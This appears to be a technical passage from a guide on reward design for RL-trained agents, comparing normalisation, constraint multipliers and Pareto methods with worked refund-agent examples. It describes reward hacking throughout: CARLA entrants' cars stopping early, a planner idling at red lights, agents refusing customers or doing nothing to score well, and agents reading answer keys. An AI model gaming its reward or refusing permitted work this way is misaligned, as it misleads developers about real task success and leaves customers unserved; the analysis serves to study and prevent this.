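The simplest alternative is to subtract the group mean and do nothing else, as Lamb and colleagues did in their budget experiments. The reward weights then apply as written. In the group of eight, a half-point difference in reward gives a half-point difference in advantage whether or not the group includes a violator, and the violator's advantage is −8.19.

That is good only if the terms start on sensible scales. Wang's agents recovered when the division was removed. But when Liu and colleagues left it out for the 1.5-billion-parameter tool-calling model, the share of correctly formatted answers was 0%, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. They attribute this to unstable training, but the scales may also have contributed, since the correctness reward had a range of 6 points and the format reward a range of 1. Ichihara and colleagues' translation model did no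 better without the division, and 71% of its outputs were not in Chinese. If one term dominates the reward, it does so whether or not all the rewards in a group are divided by the same number.

Ichihara and colleagues also tried dividing each term by a fixed standard deviation estimated from earlier data. The model didn't neglect accuracy for readability, and they conclude that choosing a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing it for every group. Tang and colleagues' driving planner likewise became safer when they divided every group by the same constant. The developer has to re-estimate the standard deviations when the tasks change.

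Hu and colleagues' own method keeps the written weights in the numerator but replaces the standard deviation with a number that depends only on how the terms correlate. In the group of eight, half a point would count for 0.46 if the violator were included and 0.50 if it were not. Their coding models had pass rates 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points higher than with GRPO.

A developer who has worked out the weights carefully should therefore prefer a fixed scale. Separate normalisation is more useful when nobody knows how the terms compare, as with scores from several neural networks.

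### Preference pairs

DPO doesn't use the standard deviation, but it too discards the size of a penalty, because each pair records only which run won. In the group of eight, a pair with rewards of 3 and −7 counts the same as a pair with rewards of 3 and 2.5, and a penalty of 20 would not change which run wins in either pair.

Guo and colleagues require a minimum margin between the two scores in a pair, and this margin implicitly changes how much weight training gives to legality relative to cost. In the group of eight runs, one of which broke the rule, a margin of 0.5 produces 25 pairs, seven of which include the violator. Raising the margin to 0.6 removes ten pairs of legal runs, so the violator's share of the pairs rises from 28% to 47%. A developer who raises the margin to filter out noise therefore also trains the agent more on legality and less on cost. If all eight runs broke the rule,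 no pair would train the agent on legality, but with DPO the developer can add a legal run from another source, such as a person or a stronger model, and pair it with each of the eight.

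## Limits and adjustable weights in place of fixed ones

With a fixed weight, the developer has to decide how many refunds make up for one violation. Many developers would find it easier to set a limit, such as allowing the agent to break a rule in at most 1% of its runs. Training can then find the weight by raising the penalty while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it while the agent stays below.

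### How a multiplier finds the penalty

The developer wants the policy π with the highest success rate S(π) whose violation rate V(π) is no higher than a limit d. Training works with the *Lagrangian*, which puts both into one formula:

L(π, λ) = S(π) − λ · (V(π) − d).

The *multiplier* λ is a penalty weight that can't fall below zero. Training improves the policy as usual, with λ as the penalty for a violation, and then updates the multiplier:

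λ ← max(0, λ + η · (v − d)),

where v is the violation rate in the latest batch of runs and η is a step size.

Suppose the limit is 1%, the agent broke a rule in 6% of the latest batch of runs, and the step size is 2. The multiplier rises by 2 × (0.06 − 0.01) = 0.10. If it was 0.50 before, a violation now cancels 60% of the reward for a refund instead of 50%. Each further batch with a 6% violation rate adds another 0.10. At exactly 1%, the multiplier doesn't change. Below 1% it falls, but by at most 0.02 per batch, so the penalty can rise much faster than it falls.

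The same formula can limit the average number of calls if that average replaces the violation rate. The adjustable steps in Lamb and colleagues' Dual and Rate rewards work on this principle.

At any moment the agent still trains on a weighted sum, which could not select policy M in the earlier example. With a limit of 5%, the multiplier stays close to 2, where P (violations in 20% of runs) and Q (none) score the same. The agent learns P when the multiplier is just below 2, which raises it by 0.30, and Q when it is just above 2, which lowers it by 0.10. The agent would therefore behave like P for a quarter of the updates and like Q for the rest, so its violation rate would average exactly 5%, although no single version of the agent has that rate. Real policies change gradually, so the swings should be smaller, but the developer still has to measure the violation rate of the deployed version.

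### When the agent can't meet the limit

An agent can usually meet a limit on violations by refusing to act, and a rising multiplier will push it to refuse if it finds no better way to meet the limit. False alarms alone can cause this. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of legal refunds and never flags a refusal, an agent that pays every refund legally appears to break the rule in 5% of its runs. To meet a 1% limit, it has to refuse four out of five customers.

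If an agent breaks the rule in every run, the multiplier rises after each batch but has no effect on training, because GRPO cancels a penalty that every run in a group receives.

*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) describes a controller that runs a hybrid vehicle's engine for 3,605 steps, after which the battery charge must be within 0.2 percentage points of 55%. The target was to meet this limit in 99% of runs, but training never reached that rate. Over the last fifth of training, the controllers met the limit in 75.4% of runs on average, compared with 27.4% for a standard method with multipliers. One of the two adjustable penalties reached its cap a quarter of the way through training and stayed there, and the other was near its cap throughout.

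Raising the cap on the main penalty did not help. In tests with one random seed, compliance was 79.7% with a cap of 350 and 49.2% with a cap of 1,000. Rownak and colleagues attribute the drop to noisier updates. A multiplier stuck at its cap is a reason to recheck the limit, the checker or the training method before raising the cap.

### Constrained GRPO

Researchers used multipliers with language models before GRPO existed. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) cites Safe RLHF (2023), which maximised reward subject to limits on safety-related costs, and Moskovitz and colleagues, who set thresholds on individual reward scores. The paper adapts multipliers to GRPO. Each rule has its own limit, and a run counts as 1 if it broke the rule and 0 if it didn't. The weights on the task and the rules always add up to 1. If the model keeps exceeding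 a limit, the weight on that rule approaches 1 and the weight on the task approaches 0.

The difficulty comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight refund runs contains every combination of three outcomes: paid or unpaid, legal or illegal, within budget or over it. If each outcome has a weight of 1, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.87, and each outcome changes a run's advantage by 1.15. Tripling the weight on legality raises the standard deviation to 1.66. Legality then changes the advantage by 1.81, while the other two outcomes each change it by 0.60, just over half as much as before, even though their weights are the same.

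As with fixed weights, the distortion appears between groups. In a group without violations, the legality weight doesn't affect the standard deviation, so success keeps its full effect there but loses half of it in groups with violations. The multiplier's next update is then based on a policy that has changed in ways the multiplier was not meant to control.

Girgis and colleagues fix this the way GDPO does, by normalising each term within the group before applying the weights. Raising one weight still lowers the others, because they add up to 1, but the standard deviation of the total no longer interferes with the weighting. As in GDPO, normalising removes the size of the penalty, but this matters less here because the multiplier supplies it.

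In a gridworld test, an agent had to reach a goal on a 10 × 10 grid without stepping on lava, which covered a fifth of the tiles, or letting its battery fall below 10%. Each kind of violation had a limit of 1%. When training summed the rewards before normalising them, both violation rates fell almost to zero early and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When it normalised each reward before summing, the rates rose towards the 1% limit, and results varied less across five training runs. In a separate test with fixed weights, a weight of just 0.01 on lava nearly eliminated lava visits when training summed first. Normalising first gave gradual control over lava visits, and the agent reached the goal more often. This is probably because in many early groups no attempt reaches the goal, so only the violations differ, and summing first gives them full effect however small their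 weight.

The second test, on the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark, used a 3-billion-parameter model that plans four seconds of driving at a time. At-fault collisions, leaving the road and driving in the wrong direction each had a limit of 1%. The objective averaged progress, comfort and similar measures. The benchmark's overall score multiplies an average of this kind by safety gates. The results are percentages, and all columns except the last are for real scenes.

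| Training | Stayed on the road | No at-fault collision | Progress | Overall | Overall, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (starting point) | 78.9 | 95.3 | 83.6 | 65.1 | 44.4 |
| GRPO on the gated overall score | 80.0 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 61.2 | 38.1 |
| GRPO, best fixed weights | 76.5 | 93.2 | 89.0 | 62.3 | 38.5 |
| PPO with multipliers | 89.1 | 98.6 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 53.6 |
| Constrained GRPO, summed first | 88.7 | 95.5 | 86.8 | 74.3 | 43.6 |
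| Constrained GRPO, normalised first | 92.8 | 95.7 | 79.6 | 77.4 | 51.6 |

The best fixed weights put 80% on staying on the road, the model's weakest point, but the model left the road more often after training. Training on the gated score also made the overall result worse. Gated rewards can help in training, as they did for Tang and colleagues' planner, but they give little guidance to a model that often scores zero.

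The multipliers helped a lot, but the car still exceeded the limits on the test scenes. The best version left the road in 7% of the real scenes and caused a collision in 4%. In the synthetic scenes, which often start from a position the driver has to correct, it left the road in 17% and caused a collision in 15%. A limit applies to training runs, and the rate in harder cases can be many times higher than the limit.

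When training summed the rewards first, the weight on staying on the road came close to its maximum and the weight on the task came close to zero, but the car kept gaining progress and never reached the limit. A possible explanation is that every plan in some groups kept to the rules, so only the task reward varied within those groups.

For school math word problems, Girgis and colleagues made short answers the objective and set limits on wrong answers, bad formatting and answers that weren't whole numbers. The table gives the share of correct answers and the average length in tokens.

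| Model size (parameters) | PPO with multipliers | GDPO | Constrained GRPO, summed first | Constrained GRPO, normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60.4%, 347 | 62.9%, 297 | 64.0%, 247 | 71.2%, 293 |
| 3 billion | 64.2%, 753 | 77.0%, 330 | 75.1%, 335 | 80.2%, 350 |
| 7 billion | 89.1%, 328 | 76.8%, 127 | 73.1%, 120 | 88.7%, 257 |

The comparison is clearest for the smallest model, where Constrained GRPO was 8 points more accurate than GDPO with answers of almost the same length. With the largest model, GDPO's answers were half as long as Constrained GRPO's, and neither method was better on both accuracy and length. GDPO might have done as well as Constrained GRPO there if length had been given a smaller weight.

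### What a limit on the average permits

The main objection to this approach is that a 1% limit permits one violation in every hundred runs. Training may use up this allowance, since the gridworld agent started breaking rules more often once the limit allowed it. The allowance is also larger in practice if the checker misses violations. If it catches 45% of them, as the stronger judge in Im's tests did, an observed rate of 1% means a true rate of about 2.2%.

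An average also lets cases where the rule can't be broken offset violations in the cases where it can. Of the shop's 1,000 refunds in the earlier example, 100 were above the agent's limit, and only those can involve an unauthorised payment. An overall limit of 1% allows ten such payments, or one in ten of those larger refunds. If the shop received more small requests, the agent could pay more of the large ones without approval and still meet the 1% limit.

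A fixed penalty has the same weakness, since it also produces a violation rate, which nobody chose. The developer can reduce the offsetting by setting a separate limit for each kind of case, such as 0.1% of refunds that need approval, each with its own multiplier. However, it takes about 3,000 such refunds without a violation to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.1%. A batch with only a few of them will usually show no violations, so the multiplier will drift down, with rare jumps up.

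When the shop can't accept even one violation of a rule, a hard block outside the reward is better than a limit. For example, the payment tool rejects large refunds that lack an approval. The critic should still count rejected attempts as violations, because an agent that keeps trying will find any gap in the block. Blocks work only for rules that code can test before the action. Rules that require judgement still need a limit, and a realistic limit is above zero because the checker raises false alarms.

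### Weights that follow the agent's progress

Other methods move the weights without any limit, according to how training is going. Lu and colleagues reward improvements to the Pareto front. They measure a front by its *hypervolume*, the size of the region that its policies dominate. On a chart of success rate against the share of legal runs, P (0.90 and 0.80) and Q (0.50 and 1.00) together dominate an area of 0.82. Adding M would increase it by about 0.01, and a policy that completed 90% of refunds without any violations would increase it by 0.08. After each training step, Lu and colleagues test the new version of the agent and multiply all rewards in the next step by

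0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔH),

where ΔH is the increase in hypervolume. The factor is 0.5 if the new version adds nothing, and 0.62 if it adds 0.08.

This factor doesn't change the relative weights of the terms. It scales every reward in a step equally, so it should make no difference under GRPO, which cancels it by dividing by the standard deviation. The GRPO results are mixed, which is consistent with this. With the factor, accuracy was higher (85.0% against 83.2%) and answers were shorter in the setting that emphasised accuracy, but accuracy was lower in the balanced setting, and answers were longer in the setting that emphasised efficiency. In training methods that don't divide by the standard deviation, the factor acts like a change in the learning rate.

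Lu and colleagues' other method does change the weights. It computes how each reward term alone would change the model, and gives more weight to terms whose changes are large and agree with those of the other terms. With GRPO, this method produced answers 650 tokens long, compared with 831 to 861 for fixed weights, at the same accuracy. It also improved the trade-off between correct and secure database code, the test closest to legality. But it would reduce the weight of a legality term that conflicts with success and varies little because violations are rare.

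*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) weights each reward term by its *coefficient of variation*, which is the term's standard deviation across the batch divided by its mean. Each term's weight is its share of the sum of these coefficients. A term on which nearly all runs score the same gets little weight, on the reasoning that its remaining differences are mostly noise. This method adds less than 3% to training time, compared with 159% to 189% for Lu and colleagues' second method.

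SAW's gains were small. On a tool-calling benchmark, it raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points over GRPO or GDPO alone. Summary scores rose from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 with GRPO, and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO. He and colleagues tested only two reward terms at a time, and neither task had a legality term.

SAW gives legality less weight as the agent breaks the rule less often, so training does less to protect the rule. Suppose half the runs succeed, and legality scores 1 for a legal run and 0 for an illegal one. If half the runs are legal, success and legality each get a weight of 50%. If 94% are legal, legality gets 20%, and if 99% are, it gets 9%. Writing legality as a penalty doesn't change these weights, because SAW first shifts negative rewards upwards until the lowest is about zero. The developer can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but it seems safer to leave legality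 out and let SAW balance only the remaining terms.

### Ranking runs by dominance

*ParetoPO*, the method that Li and colleagues propose, does away with the sum for most of the comparison. After a first stage that uses a smoothed version of the hypervolume factor, it sorts the runs in each group into ranks. Runs that no other run dominates get rank 1, runs that only those dominate get rank 2, and so on. A run's advantage is

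A = (number of ranks − its rank + 1) + β · (s − 0.5),

where s is its weighted sum of rewards, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within its rank. β is at most 1 (0.5 in the experiments), so the weights decide the order within a rank and can never lift a run above one in a better rank.

The table gives accuracy and the average number of tool calls for models with 7 billion parameters. The mathematics models could run Python code, and the question-answering models could search Wikipedia. OTC-GRPO penalises tool calls, and MO-GRPO is Ichihara and colleagues' method.

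| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on accuracy alone | 82.2%, 2.2 | 26.7%, 2.1 | 39.9%, 1.7 | 34.1%, 2.1 |
| OTC-GRPO | 81.0%, 1.5 | 23.3%, 0.8 | 44.4%, 1.0 | 36.6%, 1.0 |
| MO-GRPO | 80.8%, 1.9 | 23.3%, 1.9 | 41.5%, 1.4 | 33.1%, 1.6 |
| ParetoPO | 84.6%, 1.2 | 33.3%, 0.8 | 50.1%, 0.9 | 45.2%, 0.9 |

ParetoPO was the most accurate on all four and made no more calls than any other method, though its lead on AIME was only two problems out of 30. Li and colleagues suggest that removing unnecessary calls also helps accuracy, because those calls add noise and make credit assignment harder.

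The ranking explains only part of this. Smaller models trained with ordinary GRPO advantages instead of the ranking lost 3.0 points on MATH500 and 1.1 on Natural Questions, and made 0.1 more calls on average. On Natural Questions, the model still scored 2.5 points higher than OTC-GRPO. The weights also still mattered, since lowering the weight on accuracy from 60% to 20% reduced MATH500 accuracy from 80.0% to 71.5%.

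Neither term in these experiments measured legality, but the refund runs show what would happen if one did. When the runs are ranked on success, legality and number of calls, A dominates D because it did the same job with fewer calls. Nothing dominates B, the unauthorised payment, because no other run both succeeded and needed as few calls. A, B and C therefore share rank 1, and D gets rank 2. Combining these ranks with the weighted sum from the earlier table (0.5 for success, 0.3 for legality and 0.2 for cost) gives advantages of 2.25 for A, 1.96 for B, 1.75 for C and 1.00 for D. After subtracting the mean, B is at +0.22 and D at −0.74, so training favours the illegal payment over the slow legal one, even though the weighted sum alone puts D above B.

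A larger weight on legality can't correct this, because weights never move a run between ranks. Dominance lets an agent trade any objective for a gain in another, including legality for lower cost. It suits accuracy and cost, where several trade-offs can be reasonable. If legality matters more than either, the developer should rank only the legal runs by dominance and place all illegal runs below them.

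### Separate policies for separate terms

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, avoid combining rewards at all. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and another, the negative policy, that learns to produce responses that fail on any of them. All the policies share one language model and differ mainly in a short learned prefix. To choose the next token, PRISM adds up the scores that the policies give to each candidate:

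z = α₁z₁ + … + α_N z_N − γz₋,

where z₁ to z_N are the scores from the N reward policies, z₋ is the score from the negative policy, and the weights satisfy α₁ + … + α_N − γ = 1. The developer can change these weights after training. The price is that the model has to process every token once for each policy, or four times with three rewards.

PRISM's accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark was 53.5%, compared with 52.1% for GDPO. On science questions, its overall score beat the best alternative by 17.8 points with one small model and 0.6 with another, and most of the 17.8-point gain came from correct formatting. Liang and colleagues also report a lead of 8.0 points with a third model, but one of the averages used to calculate it doesn't match its components. The lead falls to 2.6 points if that average is calculated in the same way as the others. They did not compare PRISM with any constrained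 method.

The adjustable weights worked as intended. With three rewards, giving a policy a weight of 0.55 for one reward and 0.25 for each of the other two always produced the best result on the reward with the highest weight.

A shop could use this to make its agent more cautious without retraining it. Suppose the success policy gives paying at once a score of 3 and asking for approval a score of 1, while the legality policy gives them 0 and 3. If the negative policy is left out, equal weights give asking a probability of 62%, and a weight of 0.8 on legality raises that to 88%. No legality weight below 1 rules out the payment, and a weight of 1 leaves only the legality policy, which can earn a perfect score by refusing every request. Each setting is also effectively a new agent, and the shop would have to measure its violation rate before letting it handle refunds.

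## High scores for unwanted behaviour

Even if a critic measures success, legality and cost without error, its formula can give the best score to a run that nobody wants. In the best-documented example, entrants to the public leaderboard competition for the CARLA driving simulator found that their cars scored higher by parking partway along the route than by trying to finish it.

### Why parking scored best

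CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the driving score as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor below 1 for each infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6.

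Driving a second kilometre doubles the completion part of the score, but driving an eleventh adds only 10%. Hitting a vehicle cuts the score by 40% in either case, so the further the car has driven, the less it gains by risking another collision.

Suppose a car commits n infractions over a full route, spread evenly, and each has the factor p. After a fraction x of the route, its score is

100 · x · p^(nx) = 100 · x · exp(−kx), where k = −n · ln(p).

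The slope of this curve is 100 · (1 − kx) · exp(−kx), which is zero at x = 1/k. If k is 1 or less, the score rises until the end of the route. If k is greater than 1, the score peaks earlier. Two collisions with vehicles per route are enough to raise k above 1. With eight, k is 4.09, and the best policy is to stop after 24% of the route, which scores 9.0, compared with 1.7 for finishing.

This calculation applies beyond cars. If the same formula scored an office agent that had 40 invoices to process and broke a rule on one in five, the agent would get its highest score by stopping after ten.

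A car can easily end a route early by stopping, because CARLA moves on to the next route once the car has done nothing for 180 seconds. A car that stops in the first quarter of a route also avoids the penalty for driving too slowly, which CARLA applies each time the car completes a quarter.

### What the teams gained

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues published a version of this calculation in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) and applied it to their system, TransFuser++, which came first in one track of the 2024 CARLA challenge and second in the other. They estimated that infractions multiplied the system's score by 0.43 per kilometre, on routes of about 10.3 km. That put the best stopping point at 1.18 km. Since both numbers were estimates, they had the car stop after 1.5 km.

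They also tested the same driver with and without the early stop on 20 public validation routes:

| Training data | Behaviour | Route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the test town | Drives on | 68.5% | 0.96 |
| Includes the test town | Stops early | 11.5% | 5.10 |
| Excludes the test town | Drives on | 50.2% | 1.08 |
| Excludes the test town | Stops early | 10.9% | 3.73 |

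Parking raised the score between three and five times without any improvement in the driving.

*CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which won the other track, also had its car stop after a set distance, once its wheels were nearly straight so that it would not block an intersection. On the leaderboard's secret routes, stopping after 1,300 m scored 3.93, after 1,800 m 4.49, after 2,100 m 6.87 and after 2,400 m 6.35. Repeated submissions averaged 5.9 and 5.8 for the two longest distances, so the difference between those two is noise. No submission drove to the end, so the total gain from stopping is unknown.

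The choice of distance may have decided who won the track. CarLLaVA won with 6.87 against 5.18 for TransFuser++, but would have lost with its scores at either of the two shorter distances. Both systems were also tested on Bench2Drive, where routes are about 150 m long. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *SimLingo* that early stopping brings no advantage on routes this short. CarLLaVA scored 85.9 there and TransFuser++ 84.2, and TransFuser++ completed slightly more routes without an infraction. CarLLaVA's 33% lead on the leaderboard therefore almost disappeared on Bench2Drive, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

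Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that every good entrant stopped early, deliberately or not, because none completed more than about 18% of its routes. Low completion is weak evidence by itself, since a car that gets stuck or takes a wrong turn also completes little. But the CARLA organisers reached a similar conclusion, announcing that participants were no longer trying to finish the route but looking for the best moment to stop.

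Despite the exploit, the leaderboard still rewarded safer driving. A car that stops at the best point scores 36.8/k, so halving its infractions doubles its score. But the leaderboard gave teams no reason to build a car that could finish.

A developer can check for this fault without training anything, by rescoring each logged run as if it had ended after each action in turn. If the highest score regularly comes before the end of the run, the formula rewards stopping early.

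### The revised penalty

In March 2025 CARLA replaced the product of factors. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the car's completion percentage is multiplied by

1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where nⱼ counts the infractions of type j. The coefficient cⱼ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.6 for a fixed object, 0.4 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. CARLA calls this penalty linear, though it is a reciprocal. The first infraction costs about as much as before (hitting one vehicle leaves 59% of the score instead of 60%), but later ones cost much less. Eight such collisions leave 15% of the score, compared with 1.7% under the old rule.

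If infractions are spread evenly and their coefficients add up to a over the full route, the score after a fraction x is

100x / (1 + ax).

Its slope, 100/(1 + ax)², is always positive, so driving further always raises the score. The table compares the two rules for eight collisions with vehicles. The last column, which assumes a 10 km route, shows an alternative from Zimmerlin and colleagues that multiplies completion by the average penalty factor per kilometre.

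| Route completed | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Factor per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| 24% | 9.0 | 10.2 | 15.9 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 13.2 | 33.2 |
| 75% | 3.5 | 14.4 | 49.8 |
| 100% | 1.7 | 15.2 | 66.5 |

The new rule removes the incentive to stop early only if the danger is spread evenly along the route. Suppose a car has driven 90% of its route without an infraction and then reaches a difficult junction. It scores 90 if it stops, 100 if it gets through and 59 if it hits a vehicle and then finishes. Stopping has the higher expected score whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 24%. The threshold under the old rule was 25%, so the revision barely changed the incentive for a car with no earlier infractions.

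Real infractions do occur in clusters. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) found that collisions made up most of TransFuser++'s infractions and that earlier collisions caused many of the timeouts and blocked cars. A car that predicts a crash therefore stands to lose more than the crash penalty alone.

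Version 2.1 also reduces the penalty for further violations by a car that has already committed many. After eight collisions, a ninth lowers the score by about 10%, compared with 40% under the old rule. If such a car had completed 90% of the route, it would score slightly higher by driving on than by stopping, even if driving on were sure to cause another collision. That may be acceptable in a benchmark, but if the score were used as a training reward, an agent that had broken several rules would have little incentive to follow the rest.

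The per-kilometre factor handles a single late collision better. In the junction example, finishing a 10 km route with a collision scores 95, while stopping scores 90. But the factor would suit a tool-using agent badly, because if the penalty were averaged over calls instead of kilometres, the agent could lower it by making extra harmless calls. A car is less able to do this, because CARLA ends the run if the car strays more than 30 metres from the route.

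### Doing nothing

Some formulas reward an agent that never starts its task. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, an older CARLA planner. Its reward adds separate terms for how well the car's speed, position and orientation match targets set by hand-written rules. When they raised the number of samples per training update from 256 to 1,024, the car learned not to drive on many routes. By standing still in its lane, it scored well on position and orientation and lost reward only for speed. The planner's driving score was 2, compared with 34 when it was trained with the smaller updates.

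The refund agent can similarly ignore the customer. Under the weighted sum 0.5S + 0.3L + 0.2E, this scores 0.50 out of a possible 1, because the agent breaks no rule and makes no calls. As an agent learns to do this, its logged legality and cost approach their best values, success falls, and more runs end without the agent changing anything.

An agent that does nothing gets less reward if savings count only in successful runs, and none if legality also counts only in those runs. But a formula that gives no reward for declining scores an honest refusal the same as a violation, so the developer has to identify the tasks that have no legal route and reward refusal in them. A heavy penalty for violations can also make refusal the best choice, as the refund thresholds showed. Whether that is a fault depends on how likely a violation really is.

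### Failing cheaply

An agent that has started a task may still maximise its expected reward by giving up, once the penalty for further calls exceeds the reward they are expected to add. Giving up is sensible if the penalty reflects the actual cost of the calls, but it is a fault if the penalty is too high or the formula leaves out the harm a failure does to the customer.

The closest example in trained agents is Lamb and colleagues' Gate-Neg, whose penalty for overruns seems to have made agents hesitate near the limit. The warning sign is failed runs getting shorter during training while the success rate stays flat or falls.

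Penalising calls only in successful runs means an agent no longer scores higher by failing quickly. However, it also removes the penalty for calls in a run that cannot succeed, so the agent has no incentive to stop before it reaches a hard limit. A developer who uses this fix should therefore set a hard limit low enough that the operator can afford to have every failed run reach it.

### Paying for violations with savings

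If a reward still counts savings after a violation, a large enough saving can outweigh the violation. DynaGraph's formula can therefore rank a short illegal plan above a long legal one, and the lunar robot's original reward reduced the penalty for power use whenever the robot broke a limit. In the logs, illegal runs have lower costs than legal runs of the same task, and violations become more common when the developer raises the weight on cost. Scoring every illegal run below every legal one, however much it saved, fixes this.

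Jaeger and colleagues observed a related trade-off in training, between safety and time. On the nuPlan benchmark, a simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car completes its route sooner. Their reward depended only on progress along the route, and a collision ended the run. Once a car had finished its route, crashing after that barely reduced its total reward. The planners learned to drive aggressively to make quick progress and took less care to avoid collisions.

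Jaeger and colleagues fixed this by giving part of the reward for survival. Of the 100 points, 60 now accrued evenly over the 15 seconds and 40 came from progress, so a crash at any time lost the car some points. However, a car could also collect 60 points by standing still. This did less harm in nuPlan than it might elsewhere, because the car starts each simulation at the speed of the human driver in the recording.

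An agent can also do the reverse and stay legal by using more of a resource that the formula doesn't count. The first version of CARLA's leaderboard had no penalty for driving slowly. According to Renz and colleagues, most systems drove very slowly, which made it much easier to react to other traffic. Version 2.0 added a minimum speed, but driving slowly can still raise the overall score despite the penalty. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests, the rule-based planner PDM-Lite averaged 12.5 km/h and broke the minimum-speed rule 4.5 times as often as their own planner, yet it had the best driving score. For the refund agent, the uncounted resource might be the supervisor's time, if the agent asks for approval of every small refund.

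### Collecting bonuses without progress

Roach's reward had another loophole. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a waiting car collected the full speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA often stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Early in training, the car sometimes learned to wait through the green light for the next red one, which earned a steady reward with no risk of a collision. In many training runs the car eventually stopped doing this, but it still slowed down as it approached a green light, presumably because this improved its chance of meeting a red one. In one example, it slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second before the light and sped up to 5 after it.

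Wang's language-model agents similarly stayed in predictable situations to collect a prediction reward. Both cases can be recognised by a rise in total reward without a rise in the share of completed tasks, often with longer runs and repeated actions.

Capping the bonus limits the damage. A more thorough fix is to reward changes in the state of the task, so that the same progress cannot earn credit twice. CrossEnv bases its reward on the increase in the share of checks passed, so an agent that undoes a step and repeats it gains nothing. A bonus for each useful call would reward the agent both times.

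### One source of reward

Jaeger and colleagues' answer to these loopholes was to replace Roach's many terms with one source of reward. At each time step t, their planner, CaRL, receives

rₜ = RCₜ · ∏ pₜ − T,

where RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completed during that step. The factors pₜ lie between 0 and 1 and reduce this credit while the car is speeding, leaving its lane, driving uncomfortably or getting too close to a collision. Serious infractions, such as a collision or a red light, end the run. T is an extra penalty of 1 point for those two and 0 for the rest.

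The whole route is worth 100 points, so waiting at a light earns nothing. An agent also gains nothing by parking early, because the factors reduce only the credit for the current step, whereas under CARLA's driving score an infraction reduces the credit already earned across the whole route.

The reward is less simple than its main idea, because Jaeger and colleagues still had to choose how strong each factor is and how long it lasts. A near-collision, for instance, halves the credit for the next 500 steps. They point out that the reward and the driving score have the same optimum, a complete route without infractions, but the two can differ on imperfect runs. A collision after 95% of the route leaves a reward of 94 points, whereas the old driving score would be 60 if the car then finished the route.

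Both rewards were tested on 36 CARLA routes of 1 to 2 km. The figures are average driving scores over five training runs, with standard deviations.

| Reward | 256 samples per update | 1,024 samples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many terms | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL, route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Large updates matter because they let many simulators collect data in parallel. With 300 million samples and 16,384 per update, CaRL reached a score of 64. Roach, trained as originally published, scored 22, and PDM-Lite scored 73. The 42-point difference between CaRL and Roach overstates the effect of the reward, since CaRL also had 30 times as much data, a wider view of the road and other training settings. When each reward was used with the update size that suited it better, the difference was 4 points, which is within the variation between runs. The simple reward kept working at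 a scale where Roach's failed, which is stronger evidence in its favour than the difference in scores.

The table also provides the best argument for a reward with many terms. With small updates, Roach's reward did better by 13 points because it gave the car guidance on how to drive at every step. Route completion provides far less guidance, and CaRL's best result took 300 million samples and a week on eight graphics processors. A developer whose agent makes slow or expensive tool calls can't collect that many samples, so frequent guidance is more useful in that setting.

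A second argument is that the goal may have several parts. NuPlan's score includes comfort, time to collision and keeping to the speed limit as well as progress. Jaeger and colleagues trained another version of CaRL that added these terms in nuPlan's own proportions. In simulations where the other cars did not react to it, this version scored 93.9, compared with 91.3 for the version with a single source of reward. Its comfort score rose from 89 to 97, while its collision score barely changed. When the other cars did react, it scored 93.1, compared with 90.6. It also had twice as much training data, so the added terms may not explain all of the improvement. In early CARLA experiments the same kind of sum made driving worse, because a parked car gets perfect scores for speed, comfort and time to collision. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the sum only for getting the highest possible score on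 nuPlan.

Another planner, GIGAFLOW, kept many reward terms but was trained with randomly varied weights, and its developers chose the weights after training. Jaeger and colleagues report that it scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, slightly above their own planner's 93.1, but used a thousand times as many samples.

The closest comparison for tool-using agents is Liu's, where the four-term reward beat a pass/fail reward only when its correctness term was a product. A developer can therefore keep several terms, as long as an agent cannot earn much from the minor ones without making progress on the task.

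Ending the run at a serious violation is harder to transfer from driving to refunds. It deters a car from crashing because the car would lose most of its reward, which it has yet to earn. In refund run B, the forbidden payment also completes the task, so the agent would lose no reward if the run ended there. The formula therefore has to withhold the credit for the payment itself.

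## When the measurements stop tracking the goal

A reward with a sound formula can still mislead an agent if one of its terms measures the wrong thing. The refund agent's critic relies on three proxies: a payment in the database, a rule checker's result and the number of calls. Training can improve the scores on all three without helping the customer or the shop.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping causes. Sometimes the reward is flawed, like the CARLA score that favored parked cars, and the developer has to change it. In other cases the reward is reasonable but the environment leaves a gap, such as an answer key in a folder the agent can read, and the developer has to close the gap.

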